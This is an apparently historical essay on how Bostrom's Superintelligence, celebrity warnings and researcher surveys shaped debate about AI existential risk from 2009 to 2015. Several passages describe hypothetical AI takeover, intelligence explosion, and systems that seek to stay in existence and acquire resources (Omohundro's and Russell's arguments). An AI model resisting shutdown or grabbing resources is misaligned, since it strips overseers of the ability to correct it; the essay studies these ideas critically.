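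*Superintelligence* sold well for a difficult book. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Superintelligence on NYT bestseller list* (2014), a notice dated 18 August, announced that it was among the top 25 on the New York Times list of nonfiction e-books. It was also number 17 on the newspaper's science list for August. Musk had recommended the book to his Twitter followers at the start of August, so nobody can tell from these rankings how many readers chose it because Oxford published it and how many because Musk recommended it.

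### What the reviewers made of it

The most careful review of the book as scholarship came a year later. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) compared it with earlier work, mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalists' books such as Barrat's, and judged it clearer, more rigorous and more complete than any of them. Brundage thought Bostrom had thoroughly refuted the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the risks of future AI for now. He was a technology policy researcher at Arizona State University who later worked at Bostrom's institute, so he was closer to the advocates than most reviewers.

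He was less sure that Bostrom had shown how fast an intelligence explosion would run. In the book's formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"):

rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

At first the developers supply most of the effort to improve the system. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it. Each improvement then increases the effort available for the next, and growth speeds up unless the difficulty of improving the system rises as quickly.

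Brundage reported several doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between spending on a technology and its rate of progress. If more effort does not reliably bring faster progress, the numerator of Bostrom's fraction matters less than he supposed. Brundage concluded that the book had shown an intelligence explosion to be plausible enough to justify research, but had not settled the question.

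He found the chapters on policy thin. Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which is hard to disagree with, but gave little help in telling them apart or changing their pace.

Doof Media's reviewer thought the real purpose of Bostrom's book was to give the field credibility. He wrote that it contained nothing new, that many of its most interesting sections came almost word for word from Yudkowsky, and that Bostrom had also gone out of his way to borrow from established academics. His main example was a long section on Hanson's scenario of a world run by computer copies of human brains. The section fits awkwardly in a book about self-improving AI, which would soon surpass any such copies, so the reviewer concluded that Bostrom had included it because Hanson was a published professor.

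The reviewer admired the result, because serious people could now discuss ideas they would have avoided when Yudkowsky was their best-known source. But he was guessing at Bostrom's motives. Bostrom told Fitch that he included the chapter on brain copies simply because he thought there was some chance that machines would reach general intelligence that way. Hanson was also an odd choice of ally, since he rejected the idea of a sudden takeover, which worried Bostrom most.

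The charge that the book's ideas were second-hand is partly right. Khatchadourian agrees that it was not meant to be deeply original, though he notes that Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s. So much of what changed in 2014 was the standing of the person making the argument. Karnofsky had implied that this would matter when he complained about endorsements.

### Hawking, Musk and Gates

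The book came out in a year when famous people were starting to talk about the subject. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gives a chronology of several of their statements. The first was by the physicist Stephen Hawking, in an article written with Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. The Huffington Post published it on 19 April 2014, and *The Independent* printed a version on 1 May. Its starting point was *Transcendence*, a new film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer.

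That article was the only prepared argument among the five statements compared below. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book in a Twitter post in August, which CBS News and *The Times* reported. In October he answered a question about AI at a symposium at MIT, and *The Washington Post* reported his answer. On 2 December the BBC interviewed Hawking about the new software that helped him communicate, and he gave his warning in reply to a question about the software. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made his statement while answering questions from the public on the website Reddit on 28 January 2015. *The Fiscal Times*, an American business site, covered it the same day.

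| Date | Statement | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Hawking and colleagues: dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction is "potentially our worst mistake ever" | Huffington Post: "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" |
| August 2014 | Musk: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." | CBS News: "Elon Musk tweets Artificial Intelligence may be 'more dangerous than nukes'"; *The Times*: "Artificial intelligence 'may wipe out the human race'" |
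| October 2014 | Musk: AI is probably "our biggest existential threat", and we should be very careful | *The Washington Post*: "Elon Musk: 'With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon'" |
| December 2014 | Hawking: AI has been very useful so far, but full AI "could spell the end of the human race" | BBC: "Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind" |
| January 2015 | Gates: machines will first do many jobs, which should be good if we manage it well, and superintelligence will be a concern some decades later | *The Fiscal Times*: "Bill Gates Is Worried About the Rise of the Machines" |

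Most of these headlines are fairly accurate. CBS kept Musk's "potentially" as "may be", and the BBC kept Hawking's "could". But the headlines left out that AI had been useful so far, that Gates was thinking of a few decades from now, and that Musk wanted people to be careful and was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. None of them explains why a machine might be dangerous, though a headline has little room for that.

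Musk supplied the most lurid phrases himself, so editors were only partly to blame. Advocates had spent years explaining that the danger involved no malice, but Musk invoked a demon, which is malicious by definition. He also mentioned the man in stories who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. This resembles Bostrom's sparrow fable and makes a reasonable point about overconfidence, but the headline mentioned only the demon. "More dangerous than nukes" had a similar drawback, because people fire nuclear weapons deliberately, whereas Bostrom feared a machine that would do harm without anyone intending it.

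*The Fiscal Times* made Gates's measured answer sound like a film by using the phrase "Rise of the Machines", the subtitle of the third *Terminator*. MIRI had itself used similar wording a year earlier, when it called Armstrong's book *The Rise of Machine Intelligence*.

The press had treated the Cambridge centre the same way in 2012, even though its founders included a former president of the Royal Society. According to the headline of a Huffington Post report that Pueyo cites, the proposed group "wants to examine evil computers".

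Pictures were usually worse than headlines, because a badly specified goal is hard to photograph. The World Economic Forum's robot hand was milder than most. Tegmark later complained that articles about Hawking's warnings typically showed an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon, and that AI researchers had lost count of such articles. He thought they combined several misconceptions, including worry about robots.

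### Reach, and what it cost

Famous supporters gave the advocates an audience that no institute could have reached alone. Far more people saw Musk's line about nuclear weapons than had read Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Musk also gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in January 2015. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of this was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. Khatchadourian observed that AI researchers applied for Musk's grants "rather than mock him".

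Karnofsky had asked for on-record statements that agreed with the institute's specific arguments and with the importance of Friendliness theory. Hawking, Musk and Gates said only that they were worried. Gates added that he did not understand why some people weren't, which conveys how strongly he felt but gives no reason to agree. All three were also famous for other things, and a specialist in machine learning has no professional reason to defer to a physicist about a machine's future goals, even though the physicist's opinion carries more weight than a stranger's.

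Journalists quickly presented this as a contest. Brundage's references include a January 2015 Popular Science article titled "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Readers who saw only that headline would conclude that the experts all agreed, when they did not. The April article could have prevented this impression, because one of its four authors was Russell, a leading AI researcher and the author technical readers would have found hardest to dismiss. But *The Independent* began its headline with Hawking's name alone, and Russell got much less of the publicity.

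Wealthy supporters drew a different kind of suspicion. Pueyo, an ecologist who took superintelligence seriously, noted that some people saw Musk's donation as a way to calm the public before hostility to AI could hurt the industry. Pueyo himself objected that the advocates treated a political problem as a technical one, asking how to align a machine's goals with its programmer's without questioning the economic system in which companies would build it.

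### Whether the publicity helped

Looking back with Fitch, Bostrom considered his first aim achieved, since many people now took the problem seriously, including some technical people and funders. He said the subject no longer needed more alarm, and the challenge was to direct the attention towards something constructive.

By then he worried that AI developers would feel that others were portraying them as villains. They might then "close rank" and deny the danger to avoid helping people who were spreading fear, which would make conversation impossible. He wanted the people building AI and the people working on its safety to become one community. He said that the hostile outcome had "not yet materialized", but he still considered it a danger. His concern is a reason to be wary of the kind of coverage that had helped make his book famous.

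Brundage complained that the attention had brought much misunderstanding, and that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas, and of what his endorsers had said, "abound in the media". Numerous opinion articles claimed to debunk Musk and Gates by listing things that current AI could not do. One of his examples, from Business Insider, offers seven reasons why Musk is wrong to believe that "Intelligent Robots Will One Day Kill Us All". In the statements above, Musk called for care and did not mention robots. Bostrom argued that keeping superintelligent systems safe is difficult enough to need research now, even if they are decades away, so the limits of current AI do not refute his argument.

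Brundage's complaint is fair to Bostrom, whose book contains the whole argument, but a little generous to Musk. Musk's remarks left out most of the reasoning behind them, and many readers filled it in with ideas from films.

Khatchadourian wrote that the dispute had taken place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and that both sides had been caricatured there, with headlines that either predicted doom or dismissed it. He found that more researchers were beginning to think the long-term questions worth addressing, but that it was hard for them to take a middle position publicly, which he attributed partly to the polarised atmosphere that Bostrom's book had helped to create. The computer scientist and writer Jaron Lanier told him that the subject was not really technology but religion, and that "one does not want to criticize other people's religions". People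 had said similar things about the singularity for years, and they continued to do so after Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book.

It is difficult to say how much the publicity did by itself, because neural networks trained on large amounts of data also made sudden progress at recognising speech and images between 2009 and 2015, which surprised researchers. Some of them would probably have become more willing to discuss superintelligence even without Musk's involvement. Musk's donation is easier to trace to Bostrom's book, which he had publicly recommended five months earlier.

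Bostrom sounded little like the headlines when he spoke to AI researchers. Khatchadourian watched him address a hall full of them at the Royal Society in 2015. Bostrom began by assuring them that he was no Luddite and would think it "tragic" if people never took machine intelligence as far as it could go. He avoided talk of existential risk and asked them to consider the danger of building an AI without attention to its ethical design. One listener objected that people could not control even basic computer worms, so they had better learn to work with AI instead of trying to contain it. Bostrom admitted to some frustration. He said people tended to think that the problem either was hopeless or would solve itself, and both views implied that nobody had to make any effort now.

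## What AI researchers thought before 2014

Advocates and journalists often said that AI researchers dismissed the danger, but few people had asked the researchers systematically. The main evidence from before 2014 is an expert panel, a series of emailed interviews and a poll. It supports the impression that researchers were sceptical about extinction, but it also shows that many expected human-level AI within a few decades and that a minority took the rest of the argument seriously.

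### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society in the field. He set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society. Its terms of reference mention Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and films about machines out of control. The panel was to address "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

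Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni, who ran a survey about superintelligence in 2016. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were not members. The panel discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, and 19 members met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 2009.

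Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report from that August, describe the work of three subgroups:

- One examined the pace of AI and popular fears about losing control of it.
- Another looked at nearer problems, such as privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminals who might use AI to write better malware.
- The third considered ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system does costly harm, and what happens when machines seem to have feelings.

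The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control. The first subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to shift attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

Summaries of the panel often leave out its other two recommendations, both of which advocates of the existential-risk argument could have endorsed. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms. They expected technical work to show how likely each form was and what risks it carried. Chalmers attempted much the same thing with the chain of premises he published the following year. Members also shared a sense that researchers should find better ways to understand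 and verify what complex systems might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes.

The interim report is weak evidence about the argument itself. It reports no vote, names no sceptics, and recommends sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort without giving them. One reason may have been the field's slow progress. Horvitz and Selman say AI scientists were open about finding it somewhat disappointing. They attribute the hope of utopia to Kurzweil and the fear of catastrophe to "popular novels and movies". They do not mention Omohundro's argument, or the possibility that a machine might do great harm by pursuing the goal its makers gave it. The panel had read about step 2 of the argument, but nothing in the report indicates that the panel considered steps 3 and 4.

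Not every member shared the general scepticism. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a blog about computational complexity, describes the blogger's conversation with David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control. McAllester said that the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected computers that people can easily converse with, and then an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. The blogger disagreed because he believed that people think in ways computers never can. The post doesn't record whether McAllester thought an intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

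### "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man"

The public heard about the panel from the New York Times before the interim report came out. In July 2009 the newspaper put John Markoff's story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, on its front page. A photograph of a robot that could plug itself in had the caption "Servant now, master later?"

The story was more accurate than its headline. Markoff wrote that the researchers "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". They worried more about lost jobs, robots that kill autonomously, and criminals who could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. Mitchell told him that he had arrived thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". The meeting made him want to speak out, but his concern was the vast amount of data that companies collect on people's lives.

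The panel wanted to reassure people, but the Times presented its members on the front page as worried scientists. The complexity blogger thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story", although he knew several panel members well and considered them reasonable. New Scientist published "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" two days after the Times article, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

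Horvitz told Markoff that he had thought a statement necessary because of "the rising voice of the technorati". He said that technologists were replacing religion with ideas that resembled the Rapture, a comparison Rees had made a few years earlier. Kurzweil's fame had helped bring about the panel, and it probably influenced the members' idea of what they were sceptical about.

### Emails from a LessWrong user

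In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, began emailing AI researchers and people in related fields to ask about the risk. He told them he was not a journalist and wanted to learn how academics saw the subject. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), 37 people answered and he probably finished in 2012, but *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, a LessWrong page named after his username, dates the last interviews to 2013.

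Kruel asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty people gave all three dates. The medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

He also asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. AI Impacts concludes that most respondents found this implausible, and quotes a selection of replies that it calls arbitrary:

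| Respondent | Reply on extinction |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." |
| Tim Finin | 0.001 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Below 1% |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% |
| J. Storrs Hall | Unlikely but conceivable, if a military builds AI into a doomsday device |
| Michael Dyer | People will certainly lose their dominance, and will survive only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around" |

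Hayes explained his zero by saying he saw no reason for a machine to have ambitions unless somebody deliberately built them in. He compared a superintelligent question-answering system to an unworldly scientist who only wants to be left alone to think. A LessWrong reader replied that such a machine could think more if it had more resources, so wanting only to think might be enough to make it dangerous. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and Hayes didn't address it in his replies to Kruel.

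Dyer, a professor who worked on language understanding, accepted more of the argument than most advocates did. He thought that robots would design new versions of themselves and drop any laws that protected people. He also thought Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was at least fifty years too early.

### How the questions shaped the answers

Kruel defined "badly done" AI as general AI that can modify itself and "is not provably non-dangerous". Several respondents objected. Leo Pape said that proof is for mathematics and that nobody can prove how even the simplest real machines will behave. By that standard, all AI would be badly done. Richard Loosemore rejected the question because he thought nobody could make such a design intelligent enough to be a danger. A low answer could therefore mean either that the respondent thought unproven AI was probably safe or that they thought it would never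 work.

The first version of Kruel's question about human extinction gave no time limit. Kevin Korb pointed out that the probability of humans going extinct eventually is 1, and Kruel then added "within 100 years". Donald Loveland, who answered the old version, said 95%, but he was thinking of a long evolution in which artificial minds replace people. John Tromp would not make predictions beyond his own lifetime. Because these answers cover different periods, they can't sensibly be averaged.

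Kruel also asked how likely a human-level AI was to become vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. In the first version of the question, the AI had a "100 GB Internet connection". Gacs called this a "sci-fi scenario" that he did not believe in. Kruel's email never mentioned Kurzweil, but Gacs thought that its questions, and the LessWrong site, seemed to owe something to Kurzweil's books, which he had not read. One LessWrong reader warned Kruel that loaded questions might make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments later, and suggested merging several of the questions.

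The choice of respondents affected the predicted dates more than the wording of the questions did. Kruel wrote to researchers who were well known or had Wikipedia pages, people he found by searching for technical terms, and anyone LessWrong readers suggested. Of the 27 respondents whose predictions were detailed enough to use, AI Impacts classified 10 as researchers in artificial general intelligence. Members of this small field believed the time had come to build general AI directly, so they were likely to give early dates.

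The medians also leave out people who declined to guess, such as Hector Levesque, an expert on knowledge representation, who answered "No idea". Among those who gave dates, Loosemore was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2025, while Korb's date for the same level of confidence was 2500. A median of twenty answers that vary this much is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

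### Müller and Bostrom's poll

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a more careful survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the full account of the poll, describes the difficulty of finding neutral words. They avoided "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "human-level" because these terms might put some people off or associate the poll with a particular group. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

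They sent the questions to four groups, about 550 people in all:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of large claims about AI.
- people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, where Müller and Bostrom were the hosts
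- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers
- the 100 living AI authors with the most citations

In the table, the dates and the chance of superintelligence are medians, and the chances of bad outcomes are means.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 30 years after that | Bad or extremely bad outcome | Extremely bad outcome |
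|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| General AI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| Most cited | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

Across all respondents, the median year was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. In the questionnaire, "extremely bad" meant "existential catastrophe".

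Müller and Bostrom wrote in their summary that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That is the figure for the whole sample, but more than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The two groups of mainly technical researchers put the chance at about one in five. They put the chance of existential catastrophe at 6 to 8%, about a third of the other two groups' figure. The 8% that Muehlhauser reported to news readers in December 2014 matches the answer from the group of most-cited researchers. That figure suits his purpose better, because those were the people whose opinion a sceptical reader would respect.

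Low response rates are a bigger problem. Seventy-one of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply, and people who find the subject silly are the least likely to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". The invitation also told the most-cited authors that Bostrom would use the results in a book with the word "Dangers" in its subtitle, which somewhat undermined the effort to use neutral wording.

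Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered, and all gave dates earlier than their group's average, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three replies are too few to draw a conclusion from. They also left "never" out of the averages, although 28 respondents ticked it for a 90% chance. If they had counted "never" as later than any year, the median would have been later than 2075.

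The answers were very different at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI. Of those who voted, 41% said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Such a simulation is a higher standard than the ability to do most jobs, and the audience included several founders of the field, who had seen many forecasts fail.

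Researchers disagreed about the danger long before advocates tried to persuade them of it. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

### Expecting the machine but not the catastrophe

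It was common for researchers to expect human-level AI by 2050 and think extinction very unlikely. These views are consistent because human-level AI is only the first of four steps in the argument for existential risk, though they may look inconsistent to an advocate of that argument.

The probabilities multiply. Suppose a researcher gives human-level AI a 90% chance this century and superintelligence a 50% chance of following it. He thinks there is then a 20% chance that the machine has dangerous goals which nobody corrects in time, and a 50% chance that such a machine wipes people out. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to what the technical groups said:

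0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%

The poll suggests that technical researchers doubted step 2 more than other respondents did. The researchers gave superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and about a 50% chance within 30 years. If machines improve slowly, people have time to notice and correct mistakes.

Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field who taught at Stanford, accepted a fast step 2 but still dismissed the risk of extinction. He told Kruel that there was a 90% chance of AI able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2100, and a 90% chance that such AI would make itself massively superhuman within five years. Together, these estimates imply roughly an 80% chance of superintelligence. Yet he put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01%, which implies that a superintelligence had only about one chance in 8,000 of killing everyone.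 His confidence that humanity would survive therefore rested entirely on steps 3 and 4. He still called LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and wanted work on safety to start at once and grow as general AI came closer.

Other respondents explained their optimism in more detail. David Plaisted thought people would be concerned enough about misuse to put safeguards in place. Levesque thought other disasters were so much more likely that, if humanity survived those, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. Gacs expected people to become irrelevant, which would leave machines with no important reason to eradicate them.

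Gacs's answer also shows why asking about extinction understates the worry. If a few people lived on only because machines let them, that might well be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but it would count as survival in Kruel's interviews. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire used the broader term "existential catastrophe" without defining it, so some respondents may have read it as extinction.

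The advocates answered that many researchers had not thought hard about steps 3 and 4, and the replies about boffins and safeguards partly support this. But the most-cited authors, who had the best claim to know how AI systems behave, on average gave catastrophe a chance of about one in twelve, far higher than most people would accept in an aeroplane or a power station. The same poll could therefore have been used to call the field either dismissive or alarmed.

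### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build general AI, made the most detailed objection of anyone who knew the advocates well. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund his OpenCog project in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research at the institute. In October 2010 he wrote a long blog post against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

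Goertzel accepted that general AI was an existential risk, and objected to "very probably". He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
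3. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless its design is provably Friendly, such an AI will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the others. Human values had changed many times and seemed fairly robust to him. He expected AI to become more capable gradually. He did not believe that anyone could prove a real machine safe, since any proof depends on assumptions about physics and on a precise definition of safety. He wanted to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and learn about their ethics by experiment. He mainly objected that the institute had shown only that a disaster could happen, and had given no good reason to expect one.

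Goertzel had a practical reason to write, because after he described his project online, strangers told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead to committing the Holocaust. He answered that delaying AI that could cure diseases was like killing his grandmother. Few AI researchers had heard the argument about existential risk in such an unpleasant form, but the episode shows how it could sound to the people whose cooperation its advocates most needed.

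In a published dialogue with Muehlhauser in 2012, Goertzel repeated that the point about random minds was irrelevant, because nobody plans to build one. Kaj Sotala, who worked for the institute, conceded that this was "a valid complaint" and tried to answer it in a draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. Sotala considered the kind of AI that Goertzel proposed, with a roughly human-like mind, goals that look Friendly and a caring upbringing. He argued that its goals would have to use concepts such as happiness, which people cannot fully define. The AI would learn these concepts from human behaviour, but many concepts fit the same behaviour. It would probably settle on slightly wrong ones, and nobody could check, because its concepts would be hard to inspect. Once people could no longer control the AI, even a small error in its concepts might be disastrous.

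This is a better argument than the one about random minds, because it applies to an AI that well-meaning people have tried to make safe. Readers still found gaps. Kruel asked why such an intelligent machine would not work out what people had meant. Sotala answered, much as Yudkowsky had, that an AI does not interpret its own programming, just as people do not decide whether to be hungry by asking why hunger evolved. The next objection was that Google Maps takes people where they want to go without sharing human concepts. Another reader, imagining how a theoretical computer scientist would see the draft, said that it seemed to number informal paragraphs "to make it seem deep and formal", and wanted a definition of general AI at the start.

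The draft makes disaster more plausible without establishing that it is very likely, which was Goertzel's point. Sotala later explained that he hadn't had time to answer the objection about Google Maps because the institute preferred him to work on other things. He said he would get back to the draft eventually. Technical critics had been asking for a careful written argument for two years.

### The dates seen from 2026

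By December 2026, the median dates for a 10% chance had passed in both Müller and Bostrom's poll (2022) and Kruel's interviews (2025). A single outcome cannot refute a 10% forecast, but AI has advanced in two of the four fields in Kruel's question, mathematics and programming. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Tromp had told Kruel that computers would master only "well-defined and specialized tasks" in his lifetime. Müller and Bostrom's standard is harder to meet, because "most human professions" includes many that require manual as well as mental work.

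In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that warns about the risk, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, the even-odds dates of 2035 and 2040 will have been at least seven years too late. Muehlhauser and Bostrom will have been off by more, since both said in 2014 that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists did.

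Researchers' answers to surveys have changed less. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, a stricter test than Müller and Bostrom's. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. In 2013 the most-cited researchers had given a mean of 8%, but a few high answers can pull a mean well above the median, so opinion about the danger may have changed little in ten years. The 2023 survey preceded the mathematical results of 2026, however, so the dates its respondents predicted may already be too late.

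## How AI researchers divided in 2014 and 2015

In 2009 the AAAI panel could discuss superintelligence quietly and set it aside. After Bostrom's book and warnings from Hawking and Musk, journalists began asking AI researchers whether they agreed. Some well-known researchers, including both chairs of the panel, now supported work on the long-term danger. Others, who had seen the same technical progress and headlines, answered that the worry was foolish or harmful.

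### Russell's version of the problem

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. He began speaking publicly about the risk at a conference panel in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out. In November 2014 he put the problem briefly in a discussion on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. The main concern, he wrote, was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By this he meant decisions whose expected results score well on the measure of success that a human designer has specified. He described three difficulties:

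- The measure may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
- Any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, like Omohundro's chess robot.
- If the measure leaves out something that people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme.

The last point is a mathematical version of the old stories about wishes. Suppose software divides 100 nurses between the operating theatres (*x*) and the emergency ward (*y*), so that *x* + *y* = 100. Its designer programs it only to maximise the number of operations, which rises with *x*. The best solution is then *x* = 100 and *y* = 0, because emergency patients don't count towards the score and moving a nurse from the ward to the theatres always raises it.

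AI researchers could not easily dismiss Russell's version of the argument as science fiction, because many of them specified objectives and optimised them for a living, and his textbook taught students to do it. His version did not depend on a conscious machine, an intelligence explosion or a predicted date, so it avoided the claims that researchers had most often rejected. He also thought the problem would soon be practical, since even a fairly unintelligent machine that works among people has to act on roughly the right values.

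Russell was also more tactful than earlier advocates, some of whom had made AI researchers sound as if they were building a doomsday machine. He compared controlling AI to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers regard as part of their field, not as opposition to it. He wrote that no one in AI was calling for regulation of basic research, and that the field should instead change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

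The comparison with fusion is too optimistic in one respect. A fusion reactor that cannot contain its fuel produces no power, so its builders must solve containment before they can sell anything. But a company could spend years selling an AI system whose objective is slightly wrong.

Russell's reputation also mattered less to the people making the fastest progress. One researcher, who had joined the field in those years because of the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, wrote in 2026 that colleagues had dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old fashioned AI", meaning the methods that came before machine learning. This gave them a reason not to listen to him, but it was unfair, because Russell had published on machine learning since the 1990s.

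Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, later criticised the field's practice of giving machines a fixed, known objective, which he called the "standard model" of AI. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to let people correct it, because they know something about its objective that it doesn't.

### What had changed since 2009

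Bart Selman had chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz and co-written its sceptical report. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk in January 2015, he recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. He explained that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel felt they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped", a reason the report had left out. Five years after the panel, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers".

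Selman attributed the change to a series of events, mainly progress in machine perception. For more than fifty years, researchers had developed programs for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would describe the surroundings, but nothing could do this well. Selman said that even Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race in 2005, drove around "blind". Once systems began to see and hear, researchers could connect their earlier work to the real world.

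The progress had also surprised the field. Selman noted that the core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed computers and data sets several orders of magnitude larger than those then available. Many researchers had given up on the networks in the meantime. Those who had not foreseen this advance had less reason to trust their belief that human-level AI was far away.

This is one researcher's impression, and he gave no figures. But Selman had helped to write the report that played down the danger, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the change. If he was right, laboratory progress influenced AI researchers more than anything the advocates wrote. But it could not have been enough by itself, because better perception makes human-level AI easier to believe in, which is step 1 of the argument, but has little bearing on steps 3 and 4. Researchers still needed someone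 like Russell to explain why a capable machine might be dangerous.

The researchers who had changed their minds disagreed about what to do. Selman contrasted AI with genetic engineering, where biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on physical containment and a ban on certain experiments, which carried immediate risks. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy that self-driving cars need. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor them.

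### The Puerto Rico conference

Selman gave his talk in San Juan at "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference that the Future of Life Institute held from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, according to the Josef Korbel School of International Studies, where one attendee taught. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission. They wanted a candid discussion, which would have been difficult with reporters present after the headlines of 2014.

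Advocates (Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre) provided the money and organisational support for the conference, but AI researchers made up most of the eleven-member committee responsible for its scientific content. The committee included Russell and Norvig, as well as both chairs of the 2009 panel and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not on the committee and had not been on the 2009 panel, but both took part in the conference.

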